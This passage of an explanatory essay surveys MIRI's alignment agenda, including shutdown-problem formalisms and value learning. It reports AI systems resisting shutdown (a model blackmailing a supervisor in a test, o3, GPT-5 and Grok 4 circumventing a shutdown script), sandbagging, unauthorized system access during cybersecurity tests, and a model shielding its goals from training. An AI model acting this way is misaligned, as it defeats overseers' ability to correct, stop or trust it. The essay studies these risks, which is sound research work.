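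In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3.75 million over three years, intending to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. It attributed the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Given the balance of its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

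### Dewey's doubts and Soares's reply

Dewey published his own reasoning in 2017. After many conversations with MIRI, he had failed to write a detailed case for the research that both persuaded him and captured MIRI's views, so he settled on a simpler one. He argued that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and that after some point people will be unable to intervene. Designers without a satisfying account of how a machine should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so designers should start from such an account. This basic understanding is supposed to protect against problems that nobody has foreseen, so the argument does not depend on any particular failure.

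Dewey agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying, and that people should worry about an advanced system unless they have a description of it that justifies confidence. He doubted that this research would provide one. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. Few AI researchers advocated the work, even among those whose judgement he respected. He gave a mature theory about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if little other alignment research existed. His estimate fell to about 10 per cent when he took other research into account.

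Dewey preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system would learn people's rules of thumb and sanity checks, which it could consult in unfamiliar situations. He quoted Christiano's argument that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they don't want the system to kill them. In this view, a system that is roughly right will ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, and their answers will gradually bring it closer to what they want. The argument fails if a system can understand what people want without pursuing it, a possibility Soares and Fallenstein had illustrated with contraceptives.

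Soares replied that the most likely result of a serious flaw was a system that didn't work. He worried more about early choices that seem small but make the eventual system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security holes. He expected a careful team to fail either by never reaching general intelligence or by seeing plainly that its system was misaligned and finding no way to fix it in a reasonable time.

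He also explained that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world has to handle it. He expected a better understanding of it to help with many kinds of failure, rather than to prevent one specific accident. This is plausible but hard to test. If no particular failure depends on a particular theoretical problem, nobody can tell from a fault in a real system whether the theory would have prevented it.

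### Reasoning that designers can't see

Jessica Taylor described MIRI's worry by dividing an AI system's reasoning into two levels. Top-level reasoning uses algorithms that the designers understand. Those algorithms produce subsystem reasoning, which the designers do not, by default, understand as an algorithm. In AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the top level includes a search through possible moves and the procedure that trains its neural networks. Subsystem reasoning is how one of those networks comes up with a good move.

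In Taylor's reconstruction of the worry, the first AI systems able to change the course of history will be good at choosing actions based on their consequences. Ordinary development will put this ability in subsystems, where it will come with a goal that is in some sense random and conflicts with human interests. MIRI hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning and build it into the system's top level, where designers could direct it at a goal they chose.

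The conclusion does not follow if people can get what they need from limited AI tools, or if algorithms that designers understand continue to do most of the reasoning. Christiano's programme aimed to align systems whose important reasoning does take place in subsystems. Taylor also said that the focus on problems like decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

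Soares clarified that he did not think designers had to understand good reasoning to build a powerful system. He would have been less worried if they had to, because they would then need to understand it before they could build a dangerous one.

### Four arguments for the research

Defenders of the research have not always valued it for the same reasons. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four arguments for it and collect the objections to each.

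| Argument | What the research would provide | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge, with no claim that this research matters most | It might speed up AI more than it helps safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agents and reasoning, perhaps without an exact theory | Other research also reduces confusion, and loose concepts may not carry over to real systems |
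| Precise specification | A theory exact enough for building at least one advanced system that people understand | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
| Prediction | A theory that shows roughly what any given agent will do, however its makers built it | The objections to precise specification apply here too |

Wei Dai has given the risk of speeding up AI as a reason he stopped working on decision theory. The other three arguments all make the research a top priority, and Rice and Manheim combine them in a logical expression, which in symbols is

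A and M and (D or (F and H) or P)

A means that AI safety matters, and M means that safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. D means that even an imprecise theory would help with alignment. F means that people can find a precise theory, H means that a precise theory would help, and P means that people can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents. Every version of the case requires M, so someone who expects safety research on machine learning to succeed can accept everything MIRI says about decision theory and still give the work low priority. This is close to Dewey's position.

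The objection about loose concepts comes from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. A theory of reasoning has to inform machine learning, which then has to inform the design of a finished AI. Shah argues that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise to remain reliable across these two steps. Manheim disputed this definition of precision in a comment on an earlier version of the paper, which riceissa (2020) posted as *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (HRAD stands for highly reliable agent design). He pointed out that every step loses some accuracy, and that a theory is useful because people can calculate how much.

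MIRI's researchers mostly argued for deconfusion. Demski, for instance, does not believe there is one true decision theory to discover, but thinks safety work is fairly hopeless while people are so confused about what agency and reasoning are. Rob Bensinger of MIRI did not expect a theory that predicts arbitrary agents to be available while general AI was still new. The researcher John Wentworth is working towards such a theory and expects to succeed. Vanessa Kosoy thinks that goal is too ambitious, because analysing arbitrary programs is almost always intractable.

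Kosoy proposed less demanding goals. The best result would be a practical algorithm with a proof that it is aligned. Failing that, researchers might prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned and then argue that a practical one resembles it closely enough. Machine learning has a precedent in deep Q-learning, a practical version of Q-learning. Q-learning has a proof that it converges on the right answers, but deep Q-learning does not. Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about MIRI's research because they deal directly with the system that people will eventually build.

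### The argument in 2026

Developers have now built very capable systems without a theory of ideal agents, as Soares and Fallenstein said they might. In Taylor's terms, these developers understand the training procedure much better than the reasoning it produces. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can align such systems without the theory.

In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic, a leading developer, relies on empirical evidence instead of such a theory. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of the training that produced the current models, and tests of the models themselves. MIRI considered this kind of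 evidence insufficient at high stakes in its 2014 agenda. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow larger.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident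 that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An assurance of safety that depends on a model's limited ability weakens as the model becomes more capable. Anthropic has raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's criticism supports the agenda's view that tests alone do not justify much confidence, but it does not show that greater confidence requires a theory of counterfactuals or a way around Löb's theorem. Better monitoring, or better methods for examining a model's internal computations, might also justify it.

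Failures in the summer of 2026, when Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, give both sides some support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Dewey had expected some informative failures to appear before AI became powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and these did. Soares had expected developers to be able to see the misalignment, and the harder question he raised was whether they could correct it in time. Anthropic does not mention confusion about logical uncertainty or decision theory in its diagnosis, although Omohundro's argument would lead one to expect harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

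Developers have departed furthest from the agenda in delegating alignment work to AI. In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability that would then help align more powerful systems. It dissolved the team responsible the following year, but developers still pursue the idea of using AI to make AI safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risks from Claude. The report also considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does poor work across many tasks. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from this, at least for the kinds of misalignment it considers most likely. Such sabotage would be especially hard to recognize in alignment research, because people often don't know what a good answer looks like.

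Outsiders can't easily establish how much research AI already does. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's evaluators saw extensive private data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

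Soares and Fallenstein accepted that early smarter-than-human systems could do some of the remaining safety research if people had sufficient reason to trust that work. A laboratory that delegates alignment research to its models needs this assurance before the research begins, and Jurkovic and colleagues found that Anthropic's evidence did not yet provide it.

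## Accepting correction and shutdown

Soares and Fallenstein expected early AI systems to contain mistakes, however good the theory behind them. Programmers who find a fault in ordinary software can stop it and rewrite it, but they would have less control over a system that could acquire hardware, alter its own code and create other agents. If the fault was in its goal, the system would also have a reason to resist repair.

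*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. It must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it should tend to repair the damage or at least report it. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes, so any agent it builds must be corrigible too. Soares and colleagues thought that failing to make an agent corrigible would be reason enough to abandon a project.

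Nobody knew how to express all of this mathematically, so MIRI's researchers studied a small part of it, called the shutdown problem. The problem is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. They saw shutdown as the crudest form of correction and therefore a good place to start, though they did not expect engineers to fit real machines with such buttons. The problem arises only for an agent that can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or talking the programmers out of pressing the button.

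In the 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues made corrigibility one part of a wider problem called averting instrumental incentives. They wanted to design and train systems that have no default incentive to deceive their operators, compete for scarce resources, and so on. A general method might also remove incentives that nobody had foreseen. For a system whose operators can switch it from one goal to another, they set three requirements:

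- The system has no incentive to cause or prevent the switch.
- It has an incentive to preserve its ability to change goals in future.
- It has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switching mechanism.

They knew of no design that met all three.

### A formal model of resource-seeking

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned part of Omohundro's informal argument for instrumental incentives into theorems. Its model divides a universe into regions. On each turn the agent chooses an action for every region, and its options depend on the resources it holds. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state.

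Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, can gather resources there at no net cost, and could use them to achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This remains true if the agent cares slightly about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

In the example, each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If people live in a region that reads 1010, and the agent cares only about another region, which reads 0000, then leaving the people alone means burning two of its own bits to flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it can flip all of its own and score 4. The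 people are no better off if the agent does care about their region, because it then turns nearly every bit there into a 1 or burns it.

Critics of Omohundro had argued that powerful machines would trade with people, or would ignore them because space contains plenty of other resources. In this model, the agent trades only if it gains more resources by trading than by using force. Plentiful resources elsewhere do not protect the region where people live, since the agent can take the resources in both places.

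The theorems follow almost directly from the assumptions, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who already accept Omohundro's argument will find them trivial. The agent in the model maximizes perfectly and is outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only crudely. The model therefore supports the claim about resources better than the claim about shutdown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalized the related claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, and concluded that the claim contains some truth but may have limited predictive value.

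### Penalties and moral uncertainty

Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of subtracting points from the agent's score for deceiving people, blocking the shutdown button or building agents without buttons. An agent with a faulty goal would still gain if its programmers believed the goal was correct, so the penalty would give it a reason to look for ways of influencing them that fall outside their definition of deception. Soares and colleagues thought it would be a mistake to build an agent that searches for such ways, even if it never found one. They compared this to a toaster that burns bread, which a sensible designer would not fix by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

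Another idea is to leave the agent uncertain about what is valuable and let it learn from people. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct any alarming behaviour by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent might then study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. It is unsure what satisfies people but certain that satisfaction is the right thing to maximize. Such an agent has a reason to resist changes to the framework within which it learns, even if the framework is wrong.

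### Making shutdown neutral

Soares and colleagues looked instead for a utility function that would give the agent nothing to gain by interfering. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The function U_N is the programmers' first attempt to state their goal, which may be wrong, and U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function U that meets five requirements:

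1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 2, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent expects 6, so it would give up anything less than 4 to make sure nobody presses the button. If the programmers raise the value of shutdown to 20, the agent expects 15 and could get 20 by making sure somebody presses the button. If the agent can't reach the button, it might do harm to provoke the programmers into pressing it.

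The values therefore have to match, but *Utility indifference*, an article on LessWrong, points out that programmers can't arrange this in advance by rescaling the two functions, because they can't foresee how well the agent's best plan will do under each. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a correction that adjusts itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent's first action a determines the compensation f:

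U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E(U_N | no press, a) − E(U_S | press, a)

E stands for the expected value. If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, the compensation is 8, so the agent expects 10 either way and gains nothing by changing the odds of shutdown. If it wins a lottery that makes normal operation worth 100, the compensation rises to 98. Once the button is pressed, the agent can't change the compensation, so it still gets the most value by shutting down.

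### What the compensation breaks

This method meets the first requirement, but it gives the agent no reason to keep shutdown working. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop on command takes a little extra work, which lowers the value of normal operation from 10 to 9.99. Without that work, the machines would keep running after a shutdown, a disaster with a value of −1,000 under U_S.

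| Software | Normal operation | Shutdown | Compensation | Shutdown with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.99 | 2 | 7.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button because the compensation cancels any penalty for a bad shutdown, however large. The agent therefore won't accept even the smallest inconvenience to avoid a bad shutdown. The same calculation applies when it rewrites its own code.

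The compensation also rewards the agent for managing the news. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, when normal operation is worth 10. The compensation then makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. More dangerously, an agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts after any bad luck, so that people would press the button.

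This second fault resembles the mistakes of evidential decision theory, and Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might fix it. The problem with the machinery looked harder to fix, because the method works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. Armstrong's version avoids that problem, but it makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

Even with a perfect way of combining the functions, someone would still have to define U_S. An agent partway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it gave up control of all its machines at once. If it had to dismantle its work first, parts of the agent would need to keep running for hours or days.

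### Interrupting a robot while it learns

Reinforcement learning can produce resistance to shutdown without elaborate planning. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches off the robot outside and carries it in, so it receives no reward. The outdoor work therefore yields an average reward of 0.5 per attempt, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather have it outside.

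Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. An agent is safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it comes to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Armstrong has shown that ignoring future interruptions in this way is equivalent, in a certain sense, to indifference.

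Q-learning already has this property. It keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action leads to, and after each step it moves the relevant estimate towards

r + γ × (the highest estimate for any action in the next situation)

where r is the reward it has just received and γ is a factor below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. A similar algorithm called Sarsa uses the estimate for the action that the agent actually takes next. Suppose the best next action has an estimate of 1, but an interruption forces the robot to take one with an estimate of 0. Q-learning uses the 1 and learns nothing from the interruption. Sarsa uses the 0 and learns to avoid situations where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it use an action that it would have chosen if nobody had interfered.

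An agent that people always stop at the same point may never find out what lies beyond it, so the guarantee requires the button to fail sometimes at first and become more reliable as the agent explores. Under one schedule, the button can work with probability 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a situation, which is 90 per cent after 100 visits and 99 per cent after 10,000. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker guarantee for an ideal agent that can learn any computable, deterministic environment, which shows that even a very intelligent agent need not resist interruption.

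Orseau and Armstrong assume that the agent's reward function is correct, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted a shutdown button for cases where the goal is wrong. An agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to keep the button working, or to prepare for a predictable shutdown at two o'clock every morning. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem. They were also unsure whether their approach extends to methods, such as common ways of training language models, that adjust behaviour directly without a table of estimated values.

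### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, returned to the idea of uncertainty about the goal in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot, R, has the goal of maximizing a person's utility but does not know exactly what that utility is. R is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch R off.

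Suppose R thinks the value of its action, U, is equally likely to be 10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If R waits, a rational person allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −6, which gives 0, so waiting is worth 5 on average. R therefore gains 3 on average by leaving its off switch alone. R treats the person's decision as evidence about the goal. A random fault such as a lightning strike provides no such evidence, so R would be right to protect itself against one.

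Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that R never does worse by waiting if the person is rational, and does strictly better if it thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The incentive to wait shrinks as R becomes more certain or the person makes more mistakes. If the person in this example chose wrongly with probability q, waiting would be worth 5 − 8q, and R would stop deferring once q passed 37.5 per cent. If R were 99 per cent sure that U was 10, it would stop deferring at an error rate of about 0.6 per cent. Sometimes people want a machine not to defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the child switch it off.

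Designers can't simply make R as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. The model also assumes that R can learn about the goal only from the person's decision. If R had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

### When the system is confidently wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a reply supported by MIRI, examines what happens when designers make a mistake in a system's beliefs about the goal. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In one example, a system can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In one system in ten, however, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus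 sign, so the system calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54.

The faulty system takes the risky option whatever the person recommends. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates an expected value of at least 2 for continuing and 0 for stopping. In 5 per cent of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in each lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

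If the programmers hard-code the system to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe option and then shut down any system that takes the risky one. Nine systems in ten are sound and yield 1, while the faulty one yields 0, so the average is 0.9. But if the system can avoid the state in which the button works, the faulty one does so. Carey found that the usual repairs don't reliably help. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound systems shut down as well. Under a simple version of utility indifference, a faulty system accepts shutdown if avoiding the button leaves it worse off, but avoids the button if it can gain trivially by reusing the button's parts.

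Carey's example is consistent with the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about the possible goals are correct. They had warned that an overconfident agent would be difficult to correct. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button precisely when their other precautions have failed, and the robot's initial beliefs are one of those precautions. He would rather have obedience depend on something much smaller, such as a single module that programmers can verify.

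Taylor and colleagues had raised the same objection in the 2016 agenda, that if a system that learns values is ever confidently wrong, the usual incentives return at once. They also considered a system that would want to shut down as soon as it realized people were trying to shut it down, because it would believe people were less flawed than it was. The obvious way to build such a system is to have it consider every way it might be flawed, but its list of possible flaws could also be flawed.

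### Gaps in an agent's preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved a more general version of the difficulty, which Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticizes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In Thornley's version, an agent can leave a button alone or make a press more or less likely. He makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, the agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and reliably tries to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. With the earlier values of 10 and 2, reducing the chance of a press from 50 to 10 per cent raises the agent's expected value from 6 to 9.2.

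Thornley's solution is an agent with incomplete preferences. It prefers one course of events to another only if it shuts down at the same time in both. It might prefer making 12 paperclips before a noon shutdown to making 10, but it has no preference between shutting down at noon and shutting down at midnight. This differs from indifference, because a small bonus would give an indifferent agent a preference. A person who can't say whether a career in law would be better than one in music usually still can't after the law firm offers another $100. Under some further conditions, Thornley's agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to shut down at each time, so it won't use resources to change those odds.

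Thorstad objects that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make systems perform worse. He also questions the assumption that an agent can't care about the tampering itself. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when asked. An agent might similarly prefer to keep working, but prefer to stop when asked.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with the approach of the off-switch game. It adds a yes-or-no shutdown instruction to each possible act and requires that preferences about the task and about shutdown not depend on each other.

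*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an agent's aims instead. Obeying people comes first, followed by preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects and finally doing the task. Large gaps between the aims' weights enforce the ranking. If the task could earn at most 1 point and disobedience lost 100, no success at the task could justify disobedience. The paper proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game, even if neither player can see everything. It also proves a limit on the probability of violations over longer periods for agents that create other agents, a case that utility indifference fails to cover. But these longer-term guarantees require the agent to have learned each aim accurately, so Carey's problem would return if it had learned the wrong idea of obedience.

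*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes making shutdown the AI's goal. This drops the requirement that an agent should not want to cause its own shutdown. Such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that designers can overcome this danger.

### Tests on language models

By 2025 researchers could test language models for resistance to shutdown. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

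Thorstad considers a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive so far. They asked 13 models to solve a series of mathematics problems, and each model had to run a command to fetch the next problem. Partway through, they told the model that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

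Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instruction told it to shut down even if this interrupted its task, but fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Schlatter and colleagues conclude that some leading models can resist shutdown and that this resistance can be hard to eliminate. A team at Google DeepMind offers a different explanation, that the models were unsure what the experimenters wanted. When the team told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to call for the next task, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that the shutdown would erase them and make way for a more capable system, which should have increased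 resistance in a model trying to preserve itself.

The DeepMind results are evidence against the models being attached to survival, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on such an attachment. He predicts that an agent will avoid shutdown because it would leave the agent's task unfinished, which fits how the models behaved when the researchers told them only to solve the problems. But an agent with a fixed goal would not have given it up because of a clearer instruction. The models behaved more like assistants weighing one request against another, and most gave shutdown priority once they understood the shutdown request. Thorstad adds that the persistent resistance came mainly from one of 13 models, on one task in which nothing harmful was at stake. The three models that resisted most all date from 2025, so their rates of resistance are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

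In October 2026 the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting from training the goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, the danger Soares and colleagues described. A model that was mistaken about its developers' wishes would protect that mistake from correction.

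Microsoft has tried to require corrigibility by rule in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code will work only if training makes models follow these priorities in situations that neither the rules nor the training examples cover.

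## Learning values from examples that leave questions open

An agent that accepts correction still needs a goal worth pursuing. Soares and Fallenstein thought nobody could write out everything people intend by even a simple instruction, because so much of it depends on context and shared culture. They wanted systems that learn their operators' preferences and act on them, and they called how to build one the value learning problem. Their example of contraceptives shows that the makers must also deliberately build the system to pursue what it learns.

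### Smiling machines

Soares argues against simple goals in *The Value Learning Problem*, which MIRI released in January 2015 as the last of the six supporting papers. One of his targets is a proposal by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought a machine would be curious and creative if it sought out patterns it could not yet predict but could quickly learn. Soares replies that such a machine could meet this goal better by building devices that encrypt long, repetitive messages. It would watch data that looked random, then reveal the key, which would suddenly make the data simple. The machine could repeat this forever without discovering or creating anything people care about.

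In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training a simple program to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building an intelligent machine that maximizes the happiness this program recognizes. The most efficient way to do this is to manufacture vast numbers of animatronic figures that smile at the program. Hibbard later acknowledged this flaw.

Soares explains the flaw with three quantities: the number of human-shaped things that look happy, their average size and their average moral worth. In ordinary life, nearly everything that smiles like a person is a person, so the three are correlated. Hibbard's goal mentions only the number. From 70 tonnes of material, a machine could make 1,000 figures of 70 kilograms each or 70 million figures of one gram each, so it makes the small ones, which have little or no moral worth. Patching the goal doesn't help much, because the machine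 can satisfy each new rule in another unintended way. If the designers insist on real people, the machine might drug them. If they forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly.

Programmers can't write a rule that recognizes cats either, but they can train a program to do it from examples. Soares considers doing the same for values, with people labelling outcomes as good or bad. (This also requires ontology identification, to find what the labels refer to.) Suppose they label many cases of happy people as good and many of pointless suffering as bad. These labels fit the rule "happy people are good" and the rule "human-shaped things that act happy are good" equally well. A learner biased toward simple rules may learn the second and still build the animatronic figures.

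A training example of a smiling machine labeled "worthless" would settle the question, but the designers might not include one because the point seems too obvious to mention. If they forget it in the training set, they will probably forget it in the tests too. A system that already rates smiling machines highly would also have a reason to remove its own learning mechanism before more training lowered that rating.

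### Modelling the operators

A system could avoid this mistake by noticing what its examples leave open and asking about it, but examples leave many things open. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about altitude, and doesn't ask whether happy people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. Anyone who knew people well would ask about brains first, so Soares suggests that the system should use its own knowledge of people to work out what they care about.

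Operator modeling is the problem of representing the operators so that the system can extract their preferences, even when its model of them becomes arbitrarily accurate. One starting point is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a person's behavior the reward function they seem to be maximizing. The usual versions define that reward in terms of observations. Suppose an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use the resources it saved to improve the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second result, although few people would if they knew the truth.

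Better knowledge of the operator can also make the method fail. An early model might represent the operator as a simple maximizer, with one part marked as the operator's preferences. A later model might represent the operator as a changing creature made of cells and atoms, and no part of it would correspond neatly to the part marked earlier. The system might also find it easier to change the operator's preferences than to satisfy the current ones. Designers can't solve this by forbidding the system to influence the operator, since every question it asks has some influence.

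Sometimes the operators don't know what they want. Normative uncertainty, the one philosophical problem in the 2014 agenda, concerns what an agent should do when it is unsure what it ought to do. Nick Bostrom suggested having the system work out what the operators would conclude if they knew more and had longer to think. Soares warns that a powerful search for moral arguments people would end up endorsing might find ones that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions. The system couldn't safely ask people which arguments are valid, because an invalid but extremely persuasive argument might convince them.

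### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could answer many moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant by a request. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they had thought.

Barnett's argument is about an explicit function that designers need, one they can consult about any outcome and that judges it about as well as an ordinary person would. A machine that merely understands people doesn't supply this function, since it might lie or stay silent, but a machine could supply it without caring about human values. Barnett did not accuse MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand people, and did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. Barnett pointed out that Soares had written that safely extracting preferences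 from a model of a human would be "no easy task". GPT-4 seemed well on the way to doing it, and it gave its judgements openly, in plain language.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, and that shaping preferences is much harder than making accurate predictions. He also wanted a machine to value things like low impact, which he thought people don't value in everyday life and so don't write about. Soares said he had predicted before GPT-4 that moral questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. He thought the hard part of specifying values was finding concepts that remain good when something powerful optimizes for them.

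Another reply compared Barnett's function to a line of code that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good. The code is short, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the phone would be slow and would lack the context of the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. Barnett also used "human values" to mean the judgements that ordinary people make, while MIRI's researchers often used it to mean what people would conclude after ideal reflection.

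Barnett seems right that part of the original case is now weaker. Soares worried about a learner that would ask about the wind before asking about brains, but a model trained on human writing can easily identify which matters more. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well so early. The analogy with contraceptives still holds, though, because o3 could describe to METR what its users wanted and had still pursued the score.

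### The tank story

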